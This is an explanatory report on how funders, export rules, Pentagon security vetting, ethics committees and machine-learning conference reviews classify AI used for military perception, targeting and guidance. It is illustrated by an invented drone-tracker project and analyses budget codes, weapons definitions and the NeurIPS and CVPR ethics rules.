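# How research assessments classify military AI for perception, targeting and guidance

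## Military perception, targeting and guidance work, and who assesses it

Military perception, targeting and guidance software helps armed forces find, choose and hit targets. Perception means detecting and identifying things from sensor data, such as camera images or radar returns. Targeting means selecting and prioritising what to strike, and guidance means steering a vehicle or munition towards it. Much of the newer software uses machine learning, in which engineers train a program on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Project Maven, a well-known Pentagon programme, automatically detects objects in drone footage.

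Many of the methods come from computer vision, the branch of AI that analyses images and video, and most of its researchers publish openly. In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) identified 469 companies and research institutes that sponsored the field's three main conferences between 2004 and 2024, and searched company websites, the wider web and existing databases for their links to military or surveillance work. They found links for 44% of the sponsors. This figure includes police and commercial surveillance as well as warfare. It also describes the sponsors' business, so it doesn't show how often the methods in published papers are used in weapons.

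Bodies that may assess software for military perception, targeting and guidance between the laboratory and the battlefield include research funders, university committees, journal and conference reviewers, military safety engineers and government lawyers. Some of them single out military work, while others treat a target tracker much as they would a civilian program for counting cars.

### From sensor to strike

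The US military's joint targeting doctrine, *JP 3-60* (2018), divides the path from sensor to strike into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For software, it helps to divide it slightly differently, into detecting, classifying, tracking, selecting, deciding, guiding and assessing the result. Militaries often call the early steps ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance).

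A detector, now usually a neural network, draws boxes on an image and scores each one for how closely its contents resemble the training examples. An engineer or operator sets a threshold, and the software drops every box that scores below it. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms but fewer misses. Driverless cars use detectors to find pedestrians, ecologists to count animals in aerial photographs, and hospitals to mark possible tumours. In the doctrine, the find step ends with potential targets. Staff may keep watching a potential target, pass it to slower planning, discard it or enter it on the no-strike list.

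Classification attaches a label to the box, such as "person" or "lorry". Civil and military programs do this the same way, but an attack requires more than a label. In the fix step of *JP 3-60*, staff combine sensor data until they have a positive identification and a location precise enough to engage the target. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, explains the stricter standard by noting that mobile rocket launchers may be lawful targets as a category, but the object in front of the sensor could still be an ice-cream van.

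A tracker joins the boxes from successive frames into a single path. It predicts from past movement where each object should appear next, then matches the predictions to the new detections by position and appearance. A driverless car needs this to treat a cyclist who disappears behind a van as the same person when they reappear. Biologists use similar programs to follow animals, and cells under a microscope. If a military tracker loses its object, the staff will probably have to repeat the fix step and perhaps the find step.

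Target selection has fewer civilian equivalents. Software can match detections against a list or a profile, rank them, and pair each with an available weapon. The mathematics of ranking and allocation is common in logistics, but the criteria for selecting targets are military and legal. Staff check that a candidate fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and estimate the harm to nearby civilians and civilian property. NATO's *AJP-3.9* defines "target" to cover areas, structures, objects, persons and groups of people, and the United States has entered a reservation because its definition is narrower. Sari describes selection as a long filtering process that begins with political guidance on what kinds of target to consider and ends with a last identification just before the attack.

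The decision is the approval to engage. *JP 3-60* places this approval in the target step and the order to attack in the engage step that follows.

Guidance software then steers the weapon to the target. It measures how far the target has drifted from its intended position in the image and corrects the steering many times a second. A camera drone follows a skier in the same way, but keeps its distance. After the strike, other programs estimate the damage by comparing images from before and after, as relief agencies do after an earthquake. A confirmed miss may restart the process for a second attack.

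*JP 3-60* notes that a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons can complete all of these steps, with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". The doctrine covers crewed and remotely piloted systems as well as automated ones, so this shortened process predates modern AI.

Detection, classification, tracking, guidance and damage assessment all have close civil counterparts, while the most distinctly military judgements are made during selection and decision. A research group can therefore contribute to several stages without working on either of those two. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that the gap between civil and military uses is unusually small in modern AI, and that researchers often do not know their work may shape combat. Their position paper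 lists more than twenty military systems with AI or uncrewed capabilities, many already deployed, but does not trace each one back to the civil research behind it.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. According to *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, an article on the law of targeting, such a system may propose what to attack, calculate expected collateral damage or suggest a course of action. It need not be attached to a weapon.

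An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. This is close to the US definition, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists with two other categories. With a human-supervised weapon, an operator can watch and halt the engagement. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. These include "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves to impact after launch but are not autonomous under the US definition.

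The Harpy, an Israeli munition from the 1980s, belongs in the other category. It circles over an area, compares the radar signals it receives with a stored library, and dives at a radar whose signals match. People compiled the library and decided how close a match must be, as the Lieber Institute post explains, but nobody picks the particular radar it attacks.

International agreement on a definition is recent and incomplete. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a report that characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together". Together they must be able to identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to an automatic UN transcript, the chair explained that the wording covers what a system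 can do, regardless of what it was designed for. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that the attackers have identified and a category within which the system finds its own targets. A system of the second kind remains within the characterisation.

Sari identifies a problem with this in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Read literally, the text could cover sensors and analysis software merely because they can supply data to an autonomous weapon, and states might then have to include them in legal reviews of weapons. It is unclear whether the experts intended this. Their text is not a treaty, and a further round of UN talks in November left open whether future measures would bind states, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. The US debate is also unsettled. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous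 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Tan treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap in the Pentagon's plans for AI in weapons.

### The test project

An invented example makes it easier to compare assessments. No such group, grant or company exists.

A university group with a civil research grant publishes a small neural network that detects and tracks people and vehicles from a drone's camera. Two years later, a company adapts the network to steer a drone in its last seconds of flight, so that the drone strikes the person or vehicle it is tracking.

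The network's place in the chain is the same whether or not a person chooses the target. Under the US definitions, the drone is semi-autonomous if a pilot marks one vehicle and the software tracks it until impact, but it is an autonomous weapon system if the company lets the software select any vehicle in an area. The change may take little new code, and the university group would not be involved.

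### Three meanings of safety

People who assess research and people who build AI both speak of safety, and they often mean different things.

At a university, the word commonly refers to protecting research participants. A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, asks about the consent, privacy and risks of the people whom researchers study, treat or record. In the test project, the participants would be the people the group films from its drone, not someone the finished weapon strikes years later.

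Engineers who build aircraft, railways and weapons use system safety engineering. They list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe an accident from each would be, and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. Assurance is the documented evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Defence has demanding rules of this kind. The US directive on autonomy in weapons, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, requires systems to be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". But the method needs a system and a use to examine, and a neural network posted on a public website is not yet part of a system and has no stated use. The method also mainly covers accidents, so a munition that explodes in storage or hits the wrong vehicle counts as a failure, but one that kills the person its operator chose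 does not.

At AI companies, safety often means studying dangerous capabilities and loss of control in advanced AI. Researchers test whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or whether it might act against its operators' intentions and resist correction. A company's frontier safety framework is its published policy on which of these capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. This work focuses on the most capable models, most of which are general-purpose. A tracker small enough to run on a drone cannot explain chemistry or make plans, so the tests would find none of these capabilities in it.

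Which of these meanings applies to the test project depends on who has it. At the university, it may need a check on behalf of the people in the footage, but system safety engineers have no reason to look at it. At the company, the engineers do have a reason, and the check is no longer needed. Throughout, the project is unlike the models that frontier safety researchers worry about, even once it is part of a weapon.

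### Dual use and misuse

"Dual use" also has two meanings. In export control and much European research policy, it describes goods and technologies with both civil and military uses. The University of Antwerp uses the term this way and notes that a legal list, rather than opinion, determines which items count. It also describes a shift from civil research that happens to have military potential towards projects designed for both purposes from the start.

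In biosecurity, by contrast, dual-use research usually means work that could do good or harm, such as an experiment that helps vaccine makers but might also help someone start an epidemic. Misuse, the plainer word for the harmful side, means using research results for criminal, terrorist or otherwise unethical ends, whoever the user is.

Misuse and military use can easily occur separately. A stalker who uses the test project's network to follow a neighbour is misusing it, though no army is involved. If a government's forces buy the company's drone and use it lawfully, the network has had a military use, but many people would not call it misuse. An applicant can therefore truthfully answer a question about terrorists and criminals without mentioning soldiers.

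### What "ordinary engineering" means

To treat a project as ordinary engineering is to judge it on accuracy, speed and cost, without asking who could be harmed by it. For a detector, accuracy has a precise meaning. Researchers run it on images in which people have already marked the right answers, and count a box as correct if it overlaps a marked object closely enough. Two fractions follow:

- precision = correct detections ÷ all detections
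- recall = correct detections ÷ all objects actually present

Suppose the test footage contains 100 vehicles, and the network returns 95 boxes, of which 90 are correct. Its precision is about 95% and its recall is 90%. Speed is the number of frames it handles per second, and resource use includes the memory and electrical power it needs. Another group can check all of these figures, which is a good reason to use them.

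These figures don't measure the consequences of an error. The five false boxes count the same whether they fall on hay bales or on a family's tent. The difference hardly matters in a traffic survey, but in a weapon it may determine who is killed. The figures also don't measure the consequences of a correct detection. Better recall on small, distant people helps both a mountain rescue team and a drone that hunts infantry, and the results table is the same for both.

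Garcia and Katirai argue that computer vision researchers tend to present their field as neutral and purely technical. There is still a case for assessing harm later, provided that someone then does so. The inventors of a general-purpose tracker cannot examine all its possible users, and whoever builds the product knows far more about its use.

### The assessments in order

The table follows a project from its first funding to its use in the field. Few projects meet every assessment, and the order varies.

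| Stage | Assessment | Who carries it out | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Grant decision, often with a label of basic, applied or development work | Funder and outside experts | Merit, usefulness, cost |
| Funding | Ethics screening | Funder, usually starting from the applicant's own answers | Legal and ethical problems in the proposal |
| Before data collection | Research ethics committee | University or hospital | People who take part in the study |
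| Publication | Peer review | Other researchers | Whether the work is new and correct |
| Release or sale | AI law, export control, company safety framework | Regulators, licensing authorities, the developer | Uses, buyers or capabilities that the rules name |
| Weapon development | Safety engineering and testing | Manufacturer and defence ministry | Accidents and unreliable performance |
| Before fielding | Weapons review | The state that acquires the weapon | Whether forces can use it lawfully |

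In the test project, the university group would deal with the upper rows of the table and the company with the lower rows, two years apart. The US directive on autonomy in weapons does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the group's camera drone, even in a military laboratory, but it could cover the company's armed version.

Some institutions check for military work early. The University of Antwerp requires its researchers to report all defence-related research, and a project may start only after a committee has given a positive opinion. The university counts research as defence-related when a defence body is involved, directly or indirectly, as client, funder, partner or end user. This definition would not cover the test project, which has a civil grant and involves no defence body during its years at the university.

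## Research funding labels: basic, applied and development

A funder is usually the first to assess a project, and often labels it at the same time as basic research, applied research or development. Basic research is done to gain knowledge without a specific product in mind, applied research is done to meet a practical need, and development produces prototypes and finished systems. For US military research, these labels help determine who may take part and whether they can publish. Some critics argue that the labels also make it easier for researchers not to think about weapons.

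### The budget codes

The US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, sorts its research and development spending into eight numbered activities, 6.1 to 6.8. The table summarises the official definition of each activity and gives an invented example. Most of the definitions appear in MITRE's *Budget Activity Codes*. The Congressional Research Service describes the newest code, 6.8, which dates from the 2021 budget request.

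| Code | Name | What it pays for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | Study of fundamentals, with no specific application in mind | How a network can recognise an object from an unfamiliar angle |
| 6.2 | Applied research | Work towards a general military need, short of a particular system | Tracking vehicles from small drones |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Components and prototypes for field experiments or simulated tests | A tracker on an experimental drone |
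| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | Prototypes in realistic operating conditions | A tracker in the prototype of one munition |
| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | Engineering and testing before full production | Live-fire tests of that munition |
| 6.6 | Management support | Test ranges, laboratories, studies | A range for the test flights |
| 6.7 | Operational system development | Upgrades to systems in service or approved for full production | A better tracker for an existing munition |
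| 6.8 | Software and digital technology pilots | Buying, maintaining and modernising software | Regular updates to targeting software |

Basic research (6.1) in this scheme can have a military purpose. Its definition rules out "specific applications towards processes or products", but requires a connection to long-term national security needs. It also lists detection, tracking, surveillance, and guidance and control among the capabilities that basic research may eventually improve. The code therefore indicates how distant an application is, but not whether it is civil or military.

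The boundary between basic (6.1) and applied (6.2) research depends on the aim of the work, and a researcher can often describe the same work as either. A study of why neural networks miss small objects sounds basic. It sounds applied if the researcher specifies in the proposal that the objects are vehicles and the camera is on a drone, though the experiments may be identical.

*235.001 Definitions*, a clause in the defence contracting rules, also uses these budget definitions to define "research and development". Most of the money goes to the later stages. In the 2025 financial year, codes 6.1 to 6.3 received $18.9 billion, or 13% of the research and development funding that the Congressional Research Service could sort by code. Upgrades under 6.7 received $51.8 billion, or 37%.

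### Technology readiness levels

Funders and engineers also use technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA devised and the Pentagon later adopted. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 3, they have evidence that the concept can work, and at level 4 the main components work together in a laboratory. At levels 5 and 6, engineers test the technology in increasingly realistic conditions, and at level 7 they demonstrate a prototype in the real operating environment. At level 9, the finished system has succeeded in actual missions.

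The readiness scale and the budget codes overlap. According to the definitions that MITRE reproduces, projects under budget code 6.3 generally have readiness levels of 4 to 6, and major programmes under 6.4 should complete levels 6 and 7.

A readiness level applies to a technology in a particular setting. A tracker that has followed skiers for years may be at level 9 as part of a camera drone, but engineers who put it in a munition have to test it again, because the munition flies faster, vibrates more and may have to work through smoke. To move a weapon's tracker from level 6 to 7, its developers must show that it works in the field, but they don't have to reconsider its purpose, because the levels measure only maturity.

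### What the labels change

Much of the openness of US university research rests on National Security Decision Directive 189, which the Reagan administration issued in September 1985. The government worried that the Soviet Union and its allies were collecting American technology, but a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities and open scientific communication were only a minor source. The directive therefore left the results of "fundamental research" unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government has to classify the work, and it can add other restrictions only where a statute provides for them.

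Fundamental research is broader than basic research. The directive's definition covers both basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It excludes industrial development, design and production.

The Department of Defense's *Fundamental Research* (2010), a memorandum by Ashton Carter, then the under secretary for acquisition, uses budget codes to define which work counts as fundamental. Basic research (6.1) counts wherever it takes place, and applied research (6.2) counts if researchers do it on a university campus. In both cases, officials should not normally restrict publication, exclude foreign researchers or manage the project in a way that brings it under export control. They may restrict applied research that is highly likely to reveal the performance of military systems, or manufacturing technologies unique and critical to defence, if the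 contract records the restrictions. From 6.3 upwards, officials may leave a project open but do not have to.

Where research is done can therefore matter as much as what it is about. A 6.2 project on tracking vehicles is presumed open at a university, but a company doing the same work in its own laboratory cannot rely on this rule. The difference between 6.1 and 6.2 hardly affects a professor's freedom to publish, though it may greatly affect how the professor sees the work.

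The one review of content that the directive requires is a check for secrets. Before awarding a grant, each agency must decide whether to classify the research, and it must revisit that decision periodically. An agency could correctly conclude that a method for finding people in drone footage reveals nothing about US weapons, and leave it unclassified without considering how anyone might use it.

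### Battlefield uses in calls for research

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, argue that the label "basic" protects researchers from moral questions about military uses of their work. They studied solicitations, which are funders' invitations for research proposals, from late 2007 to late 2023. They started with 46,175 from the US government's grants website, kept the 9,292 from the Department of Defense, and discarded everything that was not a PDF, which left 7,187 documents.

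The three researchers used three computational methods to explore the collection. A searchable database let them search for words and filter the results by date or agency. A clustering program grouped documents whose titles differed by only a few characters, which revealed programmes that the department reissues periodically. A topic model, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together, sorted passages into 40 themes. The researchers then selected documents to read closely. They did not try to measure how common any feature was, and they call their analyses indicative.

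Several calls for basic research named battlefield uses. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, a programme for university scientists, asked for "ambitious 'blue sky' research" that was also relevant to national security. It suggested that studies of neural activity could help connect soldiers to future AI agents. In a programme for historically Black colleges and universities, the Army Research Office invited work on laser sensing, which it said could support "field artillery targeting". Another call offered basic research funding for an "Internet of Battlefield Things", with a route to applied funding afterwards.

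The Air Force Research Laboratory's Munitions Directorate included a research area named "Autonomous Target Recognition" in its call "Air Delivered Effects". The directorate asked for ways to train software on artificial images of targets so that it would recognise real ones, and for software that passes target information from surveillance sensors to a weapon. Widder and colleagues use this as an example of an openly military application, and don't claim that the directorate described it as basic research. They also found a Navy call that invited basic and applied AI work together, with little apparent distinction between the two.

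The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military technology, was often just as explicit about the military purpose of the research it sought. In 2010 its Mind's Eye programme sought a "smart camera" for unmanned ground vehicles that would recognise actions such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint or a person leaving a building. The camera was supposed to learn what was normal in a scene and send text alerts about anything of interest. In 2019 another DARPA office asked for ideas that would give US forces "increased lethality", partly by spreading the steps from finding a target to assessing the strike across many crewed and uncrewed vehicles.

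### The "one small problem" pattern

Widder and colleagues also compared successive calls from three programmes that the department labels basic research: the Vannevar Bush fellowship; the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, which mainly funds science and engineering; and the Minerva Research Initiative, which funds social science.

The funding calls often followed a pattern that the paper labels "one small problem". The funder praises a method's progress, says that it does not yet work under realistic conditions, and offers money to fix this. In a 2021 call, for example, the funder described the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, at games such as chess and Go. The funder then questioned whether the method would work on practical problems. According to the paper, this pattern lets funders present past spending as worthwhile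 while directing the next round of research towards military conditions.

The department's opinion of deep learning, the method behind most modern image recognition, changed quickly. In calls from 2017 and 2018, it criticized the method's "crippling fragility", and in several it prohibited applicants from using it. In a 2020 call, the department cited the success of self-driving cars as evidence for machine learning, while admitting that tiny disturbances could easily defeat deep learning. Widder and colleagues object that at the time no self-driving car had moved beyond trials in narrowly defined settings.

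The pattern is weak evidence of anything specifically military, because every funder has to explain why a field is promising and why it still needs money. A call for cancer research could follow the same outline, and the study has no civil calls for comparison. The details of the problems are stronger evidence. A funder that asks for a way to recognize real targets by training on artificial images has chosen a military problem for the researchers to solve.

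### Carnegie Mellon and the Crusher

Carnegie Mellon University, a leading centre for robotics and AI, applies its own labels to research. Widder and colleagues report that 42% of the university's research funding came from the Department of Defense. A 1988 university policy requires that researchers be free, by default, to publish the work this money funds. The policy permits restricted work in "semi-autonomous units" outside the academic departments and, by exception, within them. The policy protects academic openness, but openly published results could still help a weapon find its target.

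The university's School of Computer Science also debated the ethics of military funding. According to the paper, the distinction there was between weapons and non-weapons research, and the Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, counted as non-weapons work because the university had not built any weapons onto it. This is defensible as a description of what the university built, and armies do use unarmed vehicles for scouting and carrying supplies. But if the army later added a gun, the vehicle would still depend on the university's perception and navigation software. Under a rule that considers only attached weapons, almost all perception research will count as non-weapons work.

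### What the calls can prove

Solicitations show what funders wanted, but not what researchers did. A physicist might include a sentence about artillery to win a grant and then spend three years on laser optics. Research funded under a vaguely worded call might also later be used to steer a missile. Tracing what was done and how it was used would mean following individual awards through the resulting papers and software to later military contracts. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that investigating the contracts granted would deepen their work.

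Their claim about moral shelter is also hard to test with these documents, because it concerns how researchers justify their choices to themselves. Interviews would be better evidence. Their examples come from a search for AI and battlefield applications, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of the department's basic research has an explicit military use.

The label "basic research" on Pentagon funding does not mean that the funder has no military use in mind. The official definition already implies this, and the calls for proposals state such uses. Applicants read the calls closely and have good reason to adapt their proposals to them, so the stated uses probably have some influence on the research, though nobody has measured how much.

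### Research exemptions in export control

Export controls cover information as well as goods. Under US rules, telling a foreign student about a controlled technology can count as an export, even in an American laboratory. Universities would struggle to operate without an exemption for research.

Section 734.8 of the Export Administration Regulations contains the exemption for dual-use items. The January 2025 version, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, excludes the results of fundamental research from the regulations if the researchers intend to publish them. Research in science, engineering or mathematics qualifies if scientists ordinarily publish such results and the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The definition has no test of purpose, so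 applied work on tracking people can qualify on the same terms as pure mathematics.

For the fundamental research exemption, the intention to publish is enough, even if every journal rejects the paper, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain. A sponsor may check a draft for its own confidential information, or briefly delay publication to protect a patent. But Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Fundamental Research Exclusion Exemption* warns its staff that they lose the exemption if the sponsor must approve publication or if they agree to limit the team by citizenship. The exemption does not cover equipment, or controlled information that someone else supplies for the project. For example, if a manufacturer lends a university the controlled design of a thermal camera, the design remains controlled.

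The regulations create an odd incentive to publish. Researchers who release a tracking program to everyone remain outside the regulations, but the regulations can apply if they keep it private because they think it is too dangerous to publish. They would not necessarily need a licence, since that depends on the item, the destination and the user, but they would face a legal question that publication would have avoided.

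Weapons and other defence items fall under a separate set of US rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which also exempt fundamental research at universities. This exemption also depends on whether the work is open. According to a summary from Stony Brook University, a university can lose it by accepting restrictions on publication or by taking government money that comes with specific controls on who may see the results.

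Under the European Union's dual-use export regulation, Regulation 2021/821, the purpose of research does matter. The regulation's controls on technology exempt "basic scientific research", defined as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Applied research on a campus would not meet this definition, although it would often count as fundamental in the United States. European researchers can instead rely on an exemption for technology and software in the public domain, which means available without restrictions on further distribution. A published tracker would therefore usually be exempt in both the EU and the United States, though for different reasons.

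The European exemptions have limits. Authorities can require a licence for some goods not on the EU's list, for example if they may be for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Weapons themselves fall mainly under national export laws.

### Vetting of foreign ties in 2026

In 2026, US defence research funding came under much closer scrutiny for researchers' foreign connections. The system dates from a 2023 policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *New US Department of Defense Policy Imposes Security Reviews for Universities* (2023), a law firm's summary, reviewers first select proposals on technical merit, and those proposals then undergo a security review.

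*After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found two overseers were too few to vet 27,000 research awards for ties to adversaries. Congress was also pressing for action. *ICYMI*, from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes more than 700 publications, just over half of those it counted, that involved partners connected to China's defence research and industry.

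In January 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, ordered a shared database of risk reviews and the development of automated vetting. The Department of War announced both measures in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. Michael also required annual spot checks of every fundamental research award with security conditions and at least 25% of the others, according to *The Week of Jan 12*, a science policy bulletin from the American Institute of Physics.

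Some of the people Sternstein interviewed worried about automated vetting. David Cattler, former head of the agency that screens people for security clearances, considered such tools extremely useful for finding patterns in large datasets but wanted human analysts to judge context and intent. Some academics feared a repeat of the "China Initiative", in which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all the charges.

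The criteria themselves are public. The Department of War (2026) publishes a decision matrix for reviewing proposals, which sorts a researcher's record into four areas:

- participation in foreign talent recruitment programmes, which pay scientists to work with or for another country
- funding from countries of concern (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) or listed foreign entities
- patents filed abroad before the United States, or together with people at listed organisations
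- affiliations and collaborations with listed organisations

For each of the four areas, the matrix states what leads to a ban, what requires the university to reduce the risk and what needs no action. Most indicators cover the past five years. A paper written with someone at a listed institution requires the university to reduce the risk, but is not enough by itself to reject a proposal. None of the four areas concerns the purpose of the research or the harm it might do.

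On 17 August 2026, the Department of War ordered 30 universities to review their ties to foreign entities of concern and report by the end of the month, or risk losing eligibility for federal research funding. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon probes 30 U.S. academic institutions for potential ties to adversaries* lists all 30, which include the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Harvard but not Carnegie Mellon. The department did not explain its selection, but *Moolenaar*, from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, notes that many had appeared in the committee's earlier investigations.

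Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. She pointed out that her organisation had helped create the government's list of problematic institutions (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance' audit on foreign university partnerships*). She also feared that universities would be held responsible for partnerships formed before the list existed.

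By 19 October the Pentagon had announced that all 30 universities had dealt with the relationships it had identified. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports that they had taken more than 80 actions to end ties, including some precautionary ones with organisations not on the list. The figures come from the Pentagon and do not show what research the partnerships involved.

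The August order required universities to assess the exposure of sensitive or export-controlled research, so the subject of the work was relevant, but the concern was that a rival might obtain it. Checks on who does the work and checks on what it does can lead to opposite conclusions about the same project. Under the matrix, a study of wheat disease with a co-author at a listed Chinese university would need attention, while a munition tracker by a team with no foreign ties would not. The tracker would matter more in an assessment of possible harm.

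The Pentagon funds research for its military use, so there is little reason to expect it to treat that use as a warning sign. Joseph Jewell, its assistant secretary for science and technology, praised universities in October for ensuring that their research "directly empowers the American warfighter". If anyone questions that use, it will probably have to be someone other than the funder.

### How the labels treat the test project

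The university group in the test project has a civil grant, so its work has no Pentagon budget code and the Pentagon does not vet its members. Most funders would call the work applied research, because the group set out to build a working tracker.

If the US Army had funded the work instead, a program manager might have labelled it 6.2, or 6.1 if the proposal emphasised how networks recognise small moving objects. The group could normally have published under either code because the work takes place on campus. Security reviewers would have checked the lead researchers' foreign funding, patents and partners, and if they found no problems, the project would have continued unchanged.

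Export control would have little effect on the group either. In the United States, the network results from fundamental research that the group intends to publish. In the European Union, the project's aim is too practical for it to count as basic scientific research, but the code is in the public domain once the group posts it online without restrictions.

The company's work would receive different labels. If the Pentagon paid for it, adapting the tracker for a strike drone would probably begin under 6.3 and move to 6.4 when engineers tested a prototype in realistic conditions. Privately funded work would have no budget code. The tracker's readiness level would fall at first, because nobody had yet tested it in a diving drone, and then rise with each successful trial. The company would presumably keep its steering software secret and would need a licence to export the armed drone. Neither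 restriction would apply to the original network, because it had already been public for two years.

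## Peer review at machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their most influential work at conferences, where other researchers review it as referees do for journals in other sciences. For a civil project, this is often the first time that outsiders examine the finished method. Reviewers mainly check whether the method is new and correct. Several conferences have also adopted ethics rules, and two large ones mention weapons in theirs.

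### From submission to decision

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) covers machine learning in general, and its 2026 handbook describes its procedure. Authors first complete a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society, and submit it in the same file as the paper. They need not write a separate section on broader impacts, and reviewers don't normally reject a paper because its authors answered "no" to some of the questions.

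Reviewers then score the paper from 1 to 4 on each of quality, clarity, significance and originality. None of these scores measures harm. On a separate part of the form, reviewers state whether the authors have adequately addressed the work's limitations and "potential negative societal impact". If they have, the reviewer writes "yes". The overall score runs from 1 to 6, and a paper with unaddressed ethical problems should not receive a 5 or 6. NeurIPS tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about possible harms.

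Reviewers can flag a paper they suspect of breaching the conference's code of ethics, and so can the area chair, who manages the reviews for a group of papers. Ethics reviewers then comment on the paper, and the authors may reply. In its retrospective on the 2021 process, NeurIPS compared this to asking an outside expert about a technical point. The ethics reviewers cannot reject the paper, but the program chairs, who run the whole process, can do so in extreme cases, however good the science is. NeurIPS can also investigate after the conference and revoke a paper's published status.

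Reviewers do not know who wrote a paper and must not try to find out. Authors leave out their acknowledgements, where they would normally thank a funder, and disclose their funding and competing interests only in the final version of an accepted paper. Anonymity helps unknown authors get a fair review, but it usually prevents reviewers from seeing whether a defence ministry paid for the work.

### Rules at four venues

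The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) covers much the same field as NeurIPS and publishes its 2025 rules in *Publication Ethics*. A paper on tracking is more likely to appear at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), which publishes reviewer guidelines. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs conferences on language software, where a researcher might present a program that summarises intelligence reports. ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* collects advice for its reviewers.

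| Venue | What authors should provide on harm | Rule on weapons | If authors do not discuss harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | A checklist, and an account of known or expected consequences | No research with the primary goal of making weapons more lethal | Reviewers can ask for a discussion, lower the score or flag the paper |
| ICML 2025 | A discussion of risks "directly associated" with the work | Weapons papers should discuss the risks of the application | Reviewers can flag the paper |
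| CVPR 2026 | Nothing compulsory, though a discussion is welcome | None in the reviewer guidelines | Reviewers should not reject the paper for this alone |
| ACL | A checklist that includes potential risks | None by name, but dual use is a listed concern | A missing section does not justify a full ethics review |

CVPR's organisers concede that computer vision has paid less attention than other AI communities to negative effects on society. They want to raise awareness "without introducing a formal policy (yet)". Their firmest ethical requirement is that authors who use personal data or human subjects must have clearance from a research ethics committee or explain how they followed ethical principles. If the data come from an existing public dataset, CVPR only encourages authors to check how the dataset's creators obtained the data.

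The ACL's recommendations compile advice from several groups and are not entirely consistent. One passage limits the ethics chairs to considering how researchers carried out the work, which would cover matters such as consent and pay. Another passage, under the heading of dual use, lists failures to consider harmful applications. The ACL also warns reviewers that a high-stakes subject does not by itself call for a full ethics review. Its examples of such subjects are medical, legal and educational, not military.

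ACL ethics reviewers look for an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. This test could miss military uses, because if researchers normally publish tracking or analysis software without discussing who might use it, another such paper is within the norms. Another ACL recommendation suits military work better. The ACL suggests giving papers to reviewers from another country, because governments and employers may put pressure on ethics reviewers.

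### "Primary goal" and "directly associated"

Under the NeurIPS code, authors should consider whether anyone could foreseeably use their technology to "harm, injure or kill people", directly or through misuse. This duty plausibly covers a program that follows people from a drone, but authors can fulfil it by thinking about the problem and writing a few sentences. The code bans only research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems".

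The ban would presumably cover a paper on making a munition's warhead deadlier. It would not cover one on following small objects in aerial video, because the goal is better tracking, even if the authors expect an army to be interested. A method for recognising tanks is harder to classify. Its authors could sincerely describe the goal as accuracy, or as protecting civilians from mistaken attacks, and the same improvement might make a weapon both more lethal and less likely to hit a civilian vehicle. The code defines neither "primary goal" nor "lethality", and it does not rule out research in which lethality is a secondary goal.

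Reviewers have to infer the research goal mostly from the paper. Some of the Pentagon's calls for proposals name battlefield uses, but a researcher who wins a grant under one of these calls can write the resulting paper without mentioning them. The funding statement might reveal the connection, but it appears only after the reviewers have finished.

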